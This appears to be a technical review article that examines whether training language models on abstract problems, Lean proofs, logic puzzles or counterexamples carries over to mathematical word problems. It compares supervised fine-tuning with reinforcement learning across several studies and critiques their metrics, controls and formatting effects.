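All five general-purpose models beat all three provers on single steps, by at least 25 points. GPT-5.6 Sol may have had a small advantage because it also translated the steps into Lean, but Claude Opus 4.8 did equally well without that advantage. The provers have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the general models are newer and far larger, so the comparison isn't a fair test of specialised training. Still, a developer who needs Lean proofs can now often use a general model and avoid the risk that specialised training will weaken its ordinary-language skills.

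The general models' advantage is less consistent on whole exercises. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 did worse than two of the small provers, although they were far better at single steps. The limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt may partly explain this, because models that reason at length can run out of tokens before they finish a long proof. The small provers may also have learned to write complete proofs compactly, which would be a real benefit of specialised training.

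## Does training on abstract problems carry over to word problems?

Training on abstract problems largely carries over to word problems. After Cao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on abstract problems, its accuracy on AIME 2024 problems told as plain stories rose from 11.0% to 39.0%. Its accuracy on the original problems rose even more, so the gap between the two forms grew. Training on stories raised story accuracy further, but how much of the gap it closed varied by test. These results concern abstract problems, the second meaning of "formal". Two smaller experiments described below use bare symbols, and none of the experiments involves machine-checked proofs.

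### Training on abstract problems, stories or both

Cao and colleagues started from the base versions of three Qwen3 models, which have had pretraining but not the later training that makes them good at answering questions. They took problems from DeepMath-103K, a large collection of hard problems in areas such as algebra, calculus and geometry, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They turned these problems into stories by the same procedure as for ContextMATH, except that no people reviewed the results. Instead, they had Qwen3-32B try to solve each story and kept only those where its answer matched the original problem's.

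This left 50,000 stories. One copy of each model learned to imitate solutions to the stories, another learned from the same 50,000 problems in abstract form, and a third learned from both sets. Each copy trained for 1,200 steps. The table shows the 14B model's accuracy in percent.

| Training data | AIME 2024, original | Plain stories | Hidden conditions | AIME 2025, original | Plain stories | Hidden conditions |
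|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 10.2 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| Abstract problems | 50.4 | 39.0 | 25.2 | 41.7 | 25.2 | 20.4 |
| Stories | 58.3 | 46.4 | 38.8 | 50.0 | 30.3 | 23.9 |
| Both | 56.5 | 52.5 | 38.8 | 47.2 | 34.6 | 26.5 |

The 4B and 8B models show the same rise in story accuracy. Averaged over the three sizes and three tests (both AIME years and MATH-500), training on abstract data added 27 points on the original problems and 22 on the plain stories. Training on stories instead raised story accuracy by another 5 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from data that contained no rewritten stories.

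Some of those 22 points probably have little to do with mathematics. A base model often hasn't learned to reason at length and finish with a clear answer, and training on either kind of solution teaches it to do so. The trained models remained far weaker than Alibaba's finished Qwen3-14B, which solves 80.0% of the original AIME 2024 problems and 64.6% of the plain stories. The experiment can't show how story data would affect a model that strong.

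Models trained on stories did almost as well on abstract problems as models trained on abstract problems. They scored less than 1 point lower on AMC23, a set of problems from another American school contest, and between 0.4 and 1.7 points lower on the MATH-500 originals.

### Whether the gap closes

A model's accuracy on stories can improve without getting any closer to its accuracy on the original problems. The next table shows this gap, calculated as accuracy on the original problems minus accuracy on plain stories, in percentage points. Each cell lists the 4B, 8B and 14B models in that order.

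| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6, 5.8, 3.8 | 4.1, 4.2, 3.1 | 11.4, 12.3, 10.6 |
| Abstract problems | 5.2, 9.0, 11.4 | 9.4, 11.5, 16.5 | 15.0, 11.7, 12.5 |
| Stories | 2.1, 2.9, 11.9 | 11.5, 11.7, 19.7 | 8.0, 8.0, 8.0 |
| Both | 5.2, 3.8, 4.0 | 8.1, 9.1, 12.6 | 9.1, 9.2, 8.9 |

The small AIME gaps before training mean little, because a model that solves 10% of the originals has few points to lose.

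Training on a mixture of abstract problems and stories removes roughly a third of the gap that remains after training on abstract data. Across all nine comparisons, the average gap is 7.8 points after the mixture and 11.4 after abstract data. The mixture has the smaller gap in eight cases and ties in the ninth. For the 14B model on AIME 2024, the mixture nearly closes the gap and stories by themselves don't help, but neither result holds across the table. On AIME 2025, the same model still loses 12.6 points after training on the mixture.

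Training on stories alone left a smaller gap between scores on the original problems and the story versions than training on abstract data did in five cases, and a larger gap in four. The larger gaps include all three cases on AIME 2025, where the models improved on the stories but more on the originals. As a share of the original score, the average loss on that test was nearly the same after training on abstract data (37%) and on stories (36%).

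The AIME results are also uncertain. Each set has only 30 problems, so narrowing the gap from 11.4 to 4.0 points amounts to about two problems, and Cao and colleagues don't report repeating any training runs. On MATH-500, a much larger test, training on stories and training on the mixture both narrowed the gap at every size. With stories alone, about a fifth of the narrowing came from slightly lower scores on the original problems, and the rest came from higher scores on the story versions.

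The story-trained models all ended up with a gap of exactly 8.0 points on MATH-500, which is odd because the 14B model is clearly better at mathematics than the 4B. A fixed group of faulty or unfairly marked stories could explain this, and the scores of stronger models on MATH-500 also suggest it. If so, training could not remove the part of the gap those stories cause.

Models still lost 21 points on problems with hidden conditions after training on abstract data, and 18 after training on the mixture, averaged over both AIME years and the three model sizes.

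### Other differences between the two training sets

The abstract and story sets contain the same problems, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions to the abstract problems and Qwen3-32B wrote those to the stories. Solutions from a larger Qwen3 model may be easier for a small Qwen3 model to imitate. This could explain why the 14B model did about 8 points better on the *original* AIME problems after training on stories. It's hard to see why stories should teach abstract mathematics better than abstract problems do. The different solutions could also account for some or all of the extra 5 points on the stories. A fair comparison would use Qwen3-32B's solutions for both sets.

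The models trained on the mixture also had the advantage of seeing twice as many different solutions. Training ran for 1,200 steps of 128 solutions each, or 153,600 in total, which is about three passes through a set of 50,000 and one and a half through the combined 100,000. DeepMath-103K includes three R1 solutions for every problem, so the team could have tested the effect of this variety by training another copy on two abstract solutions to each problem and no stories.

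Keeping only the stories that Qwen3-32B had solved may have limited what a model could learn from the story data. The check removed many faulty stories, but also sound ones that Qwen3-32B misread, which might have been the most useful practice in formulation. The team restricted the abstract set to the same problems, so the selection didn't give either set an advantage in the mathematics it covered.

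A more serious problem is that the training and test stories came from the same procedure. A model could learn how these stories usually phrase things, for example that a "calibration offset" means adding a constant, without getting better at reading other prose. Testing on stories written by people would show how far the improvement extends. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), which trains models to handle long documents, offers another possible test. It also turns DeepMath problems into narratives, but splits the conditions into at least five fragments and scatters them through unrelated text.

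Cao and colleagues tested the models on MATH-Perturb, whose small edits to problems either leave the usual method working or make it fail, and concluded that story training makes models more robust to such changes. But accuracy was about 13 points lower on the edits that make the usual method fail, whichever data the models had trained on. The higher scores reflect better mathematics in general and don't suggest that the models relied less on familiar methods.

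### More training on contest mathematics

Many developers take a model that already reasons well and train it further on contest problems. Cao and colleagues argue that this can specialise the model too narrowly in the standard contest format. They say the first round of fine-tuning also helps with the story versions, while later rounds improve only the AIME scores. The next table compares each model with the one it came from. Each cell gives the change in points on the original problems, then on the plain stories.

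| Starting model and later model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B to R1-Distil-Qwen-7B | +38.0, +33.3 | +36.7, +19.2 | +42.6, +37.2 |
| R1-Distil-Qwen-7B to AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B | +20.4, +8.8 | +12.5, +4.2 | +2.5, +5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B to R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +1.2, −6.5 | +1.2, 0.0 | −0.3, −3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B to AReaL-boba-2-8B | +0.4, −3.2 | +3.3, −0.4 | +0.5, +1.0 |
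| Qwen3-14B to AReaL-boba-2-14B | +2.9, +1.2 | +0.4, +2.9 | −0.7, +1.0 |

R1-0528-Qwen3-8B fits the claim best. It gained about 1 point on the original AIME problems but lost accuracy on the AIME 2024 stories and on the MATH-500 stories, which are stronger evidence because there are more of them. The 32-billion-parameter AReaL model also fits on AIME 2025, where it gained 7.1 points on the originals and 0.6 on the stories. The 14-billion-parameter version doesn't fit, since it improved on the stories in all three tests.

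In Cao and colleagues' results, AceMath improved on the AIME stories after the extra training, but by less than half as much as on the originals. They nonetheless give it as one of their two examples of a model that improved on AIME but not on the stories. Its score on the versions with hidden conditions rose roughly in proportion to its score on the originals. It was 48% of the original score on AIME 2024 both before and after the training, and rose from 36% to 42% of the original score on AIME 2025. On MATH-500, AceMath gained more on the stories than on the originals, perhaps because its score on the originals was already near the maximum.

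Two models built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B show how much the details of training matter. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Oat-Zero gained 21 points on the original problems but only 7.5 on the story versions, while DeepMath-Zero-Math-7B gained 33 and 27 points, respectively. Further training on contest mathematics can widen the gap between the two versions, but the evidence that it lowers accuracy on story problems comes mainly from one model.

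### Practice with calculations alone

Training on bare arithmetic can also help models solve word problems, at least when their mistakes are in calculation. Gangwar, Bhat and Kani (2025), in *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models*, trained small versions of FlanT5 and GPT-2 on nearly 1.3 million computer-generated calculations before training them on GSM8K. In one GSM8K problem, Dylan buys 38 chicken sausages and 6 more fish sausages than chicken sausages. Without the arithmetic training, FlanT5-Large correctly wrote 6 + 38 for the number of fish sausages but calculated 42. The version with that training got 44 and solved the problem.

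Training on arithmetic first raised accuracy on GSM8K by 3.9 to 5.3 points in all five models when the second stage used about 175,000 GSM8K solutions. FlanT5-Large rose from 22.4% to 27.7% on GSM8K and from 45.0% to 73.3% on MultiArith, which has easier problems. When the second stage used only the 6,961 original solutions, the two larger GPT-2 models did slightly worse on GSM8K with the arithmetic training than without it. Gangwar and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic training had made the models harder to adapt and that a small second dataset couldn't make up for this.

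This is positive transfer of skill in calculation, not formulation. Current models seldom get such sums wrong when they write out their work, so they have much less to gain from it.

A better GSM8K score after training doesn't always mean that mathematical skill has transferred. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) reports that models improved on GSM8K after fine-tuning on classification tasks, and attributes the gain to greater sensitivity to the kinds of sentence structure found in word problems. If that explanation is right, a model can improve at word problems by learning to read them more accurately.

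### A model trained only to formulate

If formulation is the weak step in the contest stories, one remedy is to train a separate model for it. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on their 50,000 pairs to turn each story into its abstract problem. An ordinary Qwen3 model then solved the problem the fine-tuned model had written. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over the five sets of stories in ContextMATH.

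| Who formulates the problem | Qwen3-8B solves | Qwen3-14B solves |
|---|---|---|
| The solver, working directly from the story | 53.9 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 48.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 53.4 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to formulate | 20.8 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained to formulate | 22.3 | 24.6 |

Dividing the work between two models did little harm in itself, since the scores fell by only 0.5 and 1.5 points when an ordinary Qwen3-14B wrote the formulations. The training caused the collapse, and it must have damaged a skill the models already had, because the automatic judge had accepted 74% of the ordinary Qwen3-8B's formulations. As a solver, Qwen3-8B gets about 74% of the original problems right with the tests weighted as in the table, so its score of 20.8% on the trained model's formulations implies that only about 28% of them were usable.

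Cao and colleagues conclude that models can't easily learn formulation from pairs of stories and abstract problems alone. They report that training was stable, with no signs of overfitting, but they don't identify the cause of the difficulty.

The most likely cause is that the pairs leave out the reasoning. Qwen3 models normally reason at length before answering, but a model that imitates these pairs learns to write the abstract problem straight away. For the drone story, it would have to produce 729 and 2,187 without first working through the clues.

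An experiment with school problems supports this explanation. Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, trained models to write general solutions to GSM8K problems in four stages:

1. A larger model replaces the numbers in the story with labels such as `in0` and `in1`.
2. The model in training splits the problem into smaller questions and answers each one in words, using the labels in its calculations.
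3. A script collects the calculations and discards the words.
4. The mathematics program SymPy puts the numbers back and works out the answer.

With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved 90.2% of the GSM-Symbolic variants, compared with 87.7% with an ordinary chain of thought. When Gao and colleagues trained it to write only the calculations, without the words, it solved 69.3%. The same change lowered a much smaller Qwen2.5 model's score from 44.6% to 23.1%. The words are removed before SymPy does any arithmetic, so they must help the model formulate the problem.

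The same study shows that training a model to imitate examples can make it worse at formulation, even when the examples include explanations. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the larger model solved 78.5% of the variants, 9 percentage points less than with ordinary prompting. Adding reinforcement learning reversed the loss.

Part of the trouble may be how supervised fine-tuning measures errors. The model learns to predict every piece of the reference text. If it writes 3⁶ where the original has 3⁷, it has copied nearly the whole text correctly, but the solver receives a different problem. The model also has to predict details that aren't in the story, such as whether the original called its unknowns a, b and c or x, y and z. Training loss can therefore fall while the model still gets the few decisive symbols wrong.

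A technical fault is also possible. For example, the trained models may have written their output in a form that the solver couldn't use. Cao and colleagues had an automatic judge for formulations but don't report its scores for the trained models. Those scores, along with a few dozen examples, would probably settle the question. Until someone repeats the experiment with the reasoning included, it is evidence against one way of teaching formulation but provides little evidence about others.

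### Answers in equations only

In *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chung and Toshniwal also removed the words, but had the model solve the whole problem. Their fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B answered GSM8K problems with a chain of equations in one of three notations, shown here for Weng's wage problem. The last two columns give the scores for the model's own final answers and for the answers that software computed from its equations.

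| Notation | Weng's problem | Model's answer correct (%) | Equations correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 12/60 = 0.2; 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Meaningful names | `hourly_rate / minutes_per_hour = rate_per_minute`; `rate_per_minute * minutes_worked = total_earnings` | 66.4 | 60.5 |
| Bare symbols | v0/v1 = v2; v2 × v3 = v4 | 52.5 | 58.9 |

Before fine-tuning, the model explained its reasoning in words and scored 83.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K solutions with their explanations also lowered the score, to 77.0%, so leaving out the words can account for only about 9 of the 15 points that the version with numbers lost. The model had extensive training before this experiment, and its own explanations may have been better than the short ones in GSM8K. The Qwen3 base models had far more to gain from imitation.

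Meaningful variable names seem to help somewhat with writing the equations, and considerably more with working out the answer. Unlike `v2`, a name such as `rate_per_minute` is a reminder of what the number is for. Chung and Toshniwal conclude that meaning is crucial for learning the structure of equations, because meaningful names beat bare symbols by 14 points. But most of that lead disappears when software does the calculation. The equations with meaningful names were then correct for 60.5% of the problems and those with bare symbols for 58.9%, a difference small enough to be chance. On GSM-Symbolic, the lead was 6 points.

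The software's scores aren't a perfect measure of formulation either. The model with meaningful names gave the right answer more often than the software did when it solved the model's equations. This could happen if the model called the same quantity `rate_per_minute` in one line and `minute_rate` in the next, because the software would treat them as two different quantities even though a person would easily see that they are the same.

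The training examples also made the notation harder to learn. In one problem, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice that. The example with bare symbols uses v1 for both the 2 that halves the price and the 2 that doubles the gift, only because the numbers are equal. The version with names calls both `divisor_two`, even though the second one multiplies. If Betty had a third of the money instead, changing v1 to 3 would also make her grandparents give three times as much as her parents. Examples like this teach a model to match equal numbers, but the symbols are meant to represent relations that hold for any numbers.

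## Does the training method decide what transfers?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on abstract problems made Qwen3 models better at word problems, but SFT on Lean proofs left one prover barely able to answer questions in words. Many researchers expect reinforcement learning (RL) to transfer more reliably because the model learns from its own attempts rather than imitating someone else's, and Chu and colleagues titled a 2025 paper *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. The experiments below mostly favour RL, but the SFT and RL runs usually differed in other ways too, and some of the measured transfer probably reflects how models present their answers.

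### Two ways to train on the same problems

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, most of them abstract. Two copies learned by SFT to imitate solutions generated by the larger Qwen3-32B. The team used only solutions that reached the right final answer. One copy imitated solutions written in Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, which produces a long chain of thought, and the other imitated solutions written with that mode off. The third copy learned by RL, making 16 attempts at each problem and receiving a reward for each correct answer.

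The team then tested the copies on mathematics, other reasoning tasks, and tasks that need little reasoning. The table shows percentage accuracy on eight of the twelve tests.

| Test | Before training | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
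| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The copy trained on long solutions came close to the RL copy in mathematics. But it lost 27 points at following instructions and 8 at programming, while the RL copy improved on both.

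### The Transferability Index

To sum up such results, Huan and colleagues calculate a Transferability Index. They first find the relative gain on each test, which is the change in score divided by the score before training. They average these gains within each group of tests and compare the groups:

index = (average relative gain on other tasks / average relative gain on mathematics) × 100

The RL copy's relative gains on the four mathematics tests average 176%. On the four tests that need little reasoning, they are 182%, 9%, 1% and 14%, an average of 52%. The index is therefore 0.516 / 1.759 × 100, or 29.3. It is positive when the other tasks improved along with mathematics and negative when they got worse.

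The index of 29.3 depends heavily on one test, CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Because the starting score was so low, this counts as a gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the index would be under 5.

Dividing by the gain on mathematics causes a second problem when that gain is small.

| | Gain on mathematics | Gain on tasks needing little reasoning | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 176% | 52% | 29.3 |
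| SFT, thinking | 157% | −65% | −41.2 |
| SFT, no thinking | 18% | −45% | −250.2 |

The copy trained on solutions without thinking lost less on these tasks than the other SFT copy. Its index is six times worse only because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, and this copy gained very little there. The same small divisor gives it an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, where its average gain was slightly smaller than the RL copy's but its index is far higher.

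The published indices for other reasoning are also doubtful. They are 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for SFT with thinking, but recalculating them from the published test scores gives 83.9 and 85.7, which reverses the order. Most of both recalculated values comes from ACPBench. On the other three tests, the RL copy gained 26% on average and the SFT copy lost about 1%, so RL did carry over better to other reasoning.

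### Forgotten skills or unmarkable answers

The SFT copies scored 2.3% and 3.3% on HaluEval, which is too low for forgetting to explain. The model has to judge whether content is factual or made up, so guessing would be right about half the time. The scores suggest that these copies rarely gave a verdict in the format the marking software required. They may have started reasoning at length when the test called for one word. That is a fault for anyone who needs a short answer, but it doesn't mean that the copies can no longer tell true from false.

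ACPBench probably shows the same effect in reverse. The team used only its multiple-choice questions, and the model's score of 10.7% before training suggests that it often failed to give a usable choice. After training, all three copies scored at least 65%. Some of this apparent transfer from mathematics to planning could come from learning to finish with a clear answer.

The SFT and RL copies also differed in more than the training method. The SFT copies learned from a stronger model, while the RL copy had only its own attempts and the correct answers. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, was 50 times higher for SFT. SFT usually needs a higher rate than RL, but a rate that high could have damaged other skills. Running SFT at several rates would show how much of the damage comes from the method rather than the rate.

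### How far each method moves a model

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference in transfer to how much training changes the model. They recorded the hidden states at every layer before and after training and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the states vary most. They averaged the states' positions along the first two directions and measured how far training moved the average.

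| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
| SFT, thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| SFT, no thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |

The models' word choices changed less under RL too. The team measured this with KL divergence, which is 0 when two models give every possible next token the same probability. On the instruction-following test, the divergence from the starting model was 0.019 for RL and 0.283 for SFT without thinking.

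In one of their examples, ten treeks weigh as much as three squigs and one goolee, two treeks and one goolee weigh as much as one squig, and the model must work out how many treeks balance a squig (three). When the RL copy solved it, only 15 tokens in its response had a different rank in the starting model's list of likely next tokens, compared with 390 for an SFT copy. For a resignation email, the counts were 14 for the RL copy and 158 for the SFT copy, whose changed words included "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively". Raw counts tend to be lower for shorter responses, but these words show that SFT had taught this copy to think aloud about a task that hardly needed it.

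All of this is good evidence that SFT changed the model more in this experiment, but weaker evidence that the size of the change decides what transfers. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the RL copy and the SFT copy with thinking changed by almost the same amount, but the RL copy improved while the SFT copy got much worse. SFT's higher learning rate could also account for some of the extra change.

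### Training on logic puzzles

A model trained by RL can get better at mathematics without being trained on any. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode off, on computer-generated logic puzzles called ScaleLogic. Each puzzle gives a list of facts and rules in rigid English, then four statements, only one of which can be deduced from the list. For example, the list might say that Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, that anyone with both properties is a mammal, and that no mammal is a bird. It follows that Alice is not a bird. The real puzzles use invented words, so knowing about animals doesn't help. The puzzles are formal logic written in English sentences, and they don't quite fit any of the three meanings of "formal".

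The team could make the puzzles harder by requiring more steps or by using a richer logic. The simplest logic has only if-then rules, and the others add "and", "not", "or" and "for all" in turn. A correct answer in the required format earned a reward of 1, and anything else 0.

After training on the richest logic with up to 14 steps, the model's average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 49.4% to 60.1%. Its accuracy doubled from 21.7% to 43.8% on AIME 2024 and rose from 83.9% to 91.5% on MATH-500. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 20 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, compared with 12 before training. It could therefore solve some problems it had previously missed every time, and it solved others more consistently. On GPQA-Diamond, average accuracy rose by about 6 points, but the share of questions it got right at least once in eight attempts fell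 by 4 points.

Wang and colleagues also compared RL with other training on the same puzzles, using the richest logic and up to eight steps.

| Training | Logic puzzles correct (%) | Average on the eight benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 49.4 |
| RL, reward for correct answers | 90.3 | 55.7 |
| RL, reward for the format alone | 37.4 | 49.4 |
| RL, random reward | 32.2 | 48.1 |
| SFT on correct proofs | 97.3 | 24.1 |

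The SFT model did best on the puzzles but lost half its score on everything else. Wang and colleagues attribute this to severe specialisation and forgetting. Some of the loss may again come from how the answers were formatted. The SFT model scored 9.2% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its training examples put the answer between special tags, whereas the benchmarks ask for a boxed answer, and it may have kept using the tags.

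The SFT model's training proofs were also short. In its correct solutions to the puzzles, it asserted 6.6 facts on average, compared with 50.5 for the RL model. Writing only the few steps that lead to the answer works for these puzzles, but it would badly hurt a model on a contest problem where the solver has to explore. The RL model was trained with the same tags and still handled the boxed answers well. The learning rate was again higher for SFT, this time ten times higher.

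### Training on counterexamples

SFT can also raise scores on ordinary mathematics while teaching something harmful. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) removed one condition at a time from undergraduate theorems and kept the cases where the result was false. The model had to give a counterexample as a single Python expression, which a small program checked. The statements are abstract mathematics, and the checking resembles machine-checked proof but doesn't use Lean.

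One theorem gives a fourth-degree polynomial as the simplest one, with coefficients in a given number system, that has √a + √b as a root, provided neither a nor b is a square. Without the condition on a, the theorem is false. For a = 1 and b = 2, it gives x⁴ − 6x² + 1, but 1 + √2 is also a root of the simpler polynomial x² − 2x − 1.

The team trained Qwen3-4B on 1,000 counterexamples with SFT, then continued with RL using two kinds of reward. The sparse reward gives credit for making the conclusion false, and the dense reward also gives partial credit for meeting the remaining conditions. The percentages below are the models' scores on standard mathematics tests, averaged over four training runs for the trained models.

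| Test | Before training | After SFT | After RL, dense | After RL, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83 | 82 | 88 | 88 |
| MATH-500 | 13 | 55 | 65 | 65 |
| College mathematics (MMLU) | 34 | 54 | 70 | 72 |
| AIME 2024 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

Zouak and colleagues acknowledge that part of the large rise on MATH-500 comes from learning to present answers in the expected format. Format could account for most of it, because Qwen3-4B scored 83.9% on MATH-500 with no extra training in the ScaleLogic experiment, well above the 65% it reached in this experiment after both stages. A model that can already solve most of these problems doesn't need training in falsifying theorems to get from 13% to 55%.

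GSM8K serves as a check, because the model already scored 83% on it and so must usually have given complete, correctly formatted answers. SFT didn't help there, and RL added 5 points. Because GSM8K consists of word problems, this is the most direct evidence in these experiments that RL on a formal task can help with them. But the check would be convincing only if the remaining 17% of answers had also been complete and correctly formatted. If a third of them had broken off before the end, a model that finished its answers could gain 5 points without reasoning any better. On AIME 2024, the gain amounts to about two problems, too few to support a conclusion either way.

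A separate test makes unfinished answers a plausible explanation. The team asked the models whether each of 347 true theorems was true. Before training, the model correctly said yes to 36%, wrongly said no to about 3%, and gave no verdict on the rest because it ran out of tokens while reasoning. When it finished, it was right more than 90% of the time.

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one of the trained models declared 70% of the same true theorems false. Every statement in its training data had been false, and it had learned to produce a counterexample whatever the question. Given a true theorem about limits of continuous functions, for example, it offered the textbook example xⁿ as a counterexample, even though xⁿ violates the theorem's assumptions. A change of format can't explain this error, which appeared in all four runs and in a second model, Gemma-3-4B.

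RL largely fixed this problem, but how well depended on the reward. With the training prompt, the SFT model recognised none of the true theorems, while the model trained with the dense reward recognised 33% and the one trained with the sparse reward recognised 66%. The two RL models were about equally good at finding counterexamples, however.

The rewards explain the gap. Under the dense reward, a failed counterexample that meets all the remaining conditions earns 0.35 points, while declining to give one loses 0.20, so the model learns to always attempt a counterexample. The sparse reward gives 0 in both cases, so declining remains a reasonable choice when the model is unsure. However, the model trained with the sparse reward also declined on 10% of the statements that were false.

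### Rewarding each step of a proof

The rewards in these experiments depend mainly on the final answer. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) reward individual steps in logic problems stated both in ordinary language and as logical formulas. Their system, Proof-R1, requires the model to give the earlier facts each step uses, the step's conclusion, and the rule of logic that connects them.

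Suppose that engineers have access to a building and Alex is an engineer. To check the step "Alex has access", a program called a solver looks for a situation in which both facts are true and Alex has no access. It finds none, so the conclusion follows. If the model had instead argued that Alex has no access because he isn't a manager, the solver would find a situation in which both facts are true and Alex, though not a manager, has access, so it would reject the step.

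A valid step that names the right rule and makes progress earns 1 point. A valid step that names the wrong rule earns 0.3, and one that doesn't follow earns 0.1 if it is well formed. The model can build on a conclusion only after it passes the check. Credit for the correct final answer goes only to the steps that the answer depends on, so the model gains nothing by padding a proof with true but useless facts.

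The team trained on one collection of problems, ProverQA, and tested on two others. The first two columns show the percentage of answers that were correct, and the last two show the percentage of the reasoning that passed the strictest check.

| Training | FOLIO, answers | ProofWriter, answers | FOLIO, reasoning | ProofWriter, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 80.9 | 38.9 | 51.8 |
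| SFT | 85.6 | 82.2 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| Proof-R1 | 90.8 | 94.9 | 59.7 | 85.5 |

Training barely improved the answers on FOLIO. The percentages fit a test of 51 problems with three attempts each, so Proof-R1 gave 139 correct answers out of 153 and the untrained model gave 136. By the same reasoning, ProofWriter had 150 problems, and the improvement there was clear: Proof-R1 gave 427 correct answers out of 450 and the untrained model gave 364. The reasoning improved on both tests, including on FOLIO problems that need rules of logic absent from the training data.

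This is positive transfer from machine-checked reasoning to problems with wording the model hadn't trained on. But it doesn't extend to formulation, because every premise comes with its logical formula attached. Zhang and colleagues also report no results on mathematics.

### Where the simple claim fails

SFT can improve performance on new kinds of task, which suggests that it does more than memorise. Huan and colleagues also calculated the index for publicly available models, and eight of the nine trained by SFT improved on other reasoning tasks. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, SFT on abstract problems improved accuracy on stories. The effects of SFT in this section range from a collapse after training on the logic puzzles to large gains after training on counterexamples. In the latter case, college mathematics scores rose from 34% to 54%, although better formatting may explain part of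 that rise.

RL doesn't guarantee transfer either. On tasks that need little reasoning, DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained with RL, has an index of −6.8, almost the same as the −6.7 of LIMO-32B, trained with SFT. Training moved DAPO-Qwen-32B's hidden states much less (1.1 compared with 7.5), so the smaller shift didn't improve transfer in this pair. However, the two models had slightly different starting points.

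What a model practises also affects what transfers. In ScaleLogic, about 100 steps of RL on the richest logic raised the benchmark average by 6.3 points, compared with 2.3 for the simplest. Among models trained on puzzles of similar depth, the gains were 8.1 points for the richest logic and 0.5 for the simplest. These runs differed in length because the richer logic takes longer to learn, but the training method was the same in both comparisons.

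Mixing other subjects into the training data doesn't seem to be enough to keep an SFT model from losing some of its abilities. Huan and colleagues repeated their comparison with 232,000 examples that included chemistry and business as well as mathematics. On tasks that need little reasoning, the SFT model's index was −56.6 and the RL model's was 38.9. On other reasoning tasks, both models had strongly positive indexes.

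A more revealing experiment would use SFT to train a model on its own correct solutions to the problems. In the studies of mathematics, logic puzzles and counterexamples, the SFT data came from a stronger language model or a search program. If a model trained on its own solutions kept its other skills, the likely cause of the damage in those studies would be imitating unfamiliar text rather than SFT itself.

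Training can also combine the methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiment with GSM8K variants, adding RL reversed the loss SFT had caused, much as it did with the counterexamples. Neither experiment shows what RL would have achieved without SFT first.

### Better reasoning, better formatting or longer answers

Training on one task can raise a model's score on an unfamiliar test because both require the same reasoning skill. The score can also rise because the model has learned to give answers in a form that software can mark, or because it now writes more before answering. A shared skill might help with the mathematics in a word problem, while better formatting would help only on tests where the model had been losing marks for poor formatting.

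| Experiment | Could formatting explain the gain? | Could the length of the answers explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, RL and SFT | Yes, especially on ACPBench | Yes |
| Logic puzzles, RL | Unlikely | Yes |
| Counterexamples, SFT then RL | Yes on MATH-500, less easily on GSM8K | Yes, if answers had been running out of tokens |
| Proof-R1 | Less easily, because SFT gained little | Unclear |

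The logic puzzles provide the best control for formatting. A reward for format alone left the benchmark average unchanged, and the model had little to gain from better formatting on MATH-500, where it started at 83.9%. Some researchers suspect that RL mostly brings out abilities a model already has. The random reward directly tests the crudest version of that idea, that any RL run on these puzzles would have helped, and rules it out.

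Neither control accounts for answer length. In the successful run, the model's answers to the puzzles grew from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600. They shrank to 900 with the format reward and to 1,200 with the random reward. The only run that improved benchmark scores was also the only one that lengthened the answers. Qwen3-4B already has a thinking mode, which the researchers had turned off, and RL may partly have taught it to reason at length again without being told to.

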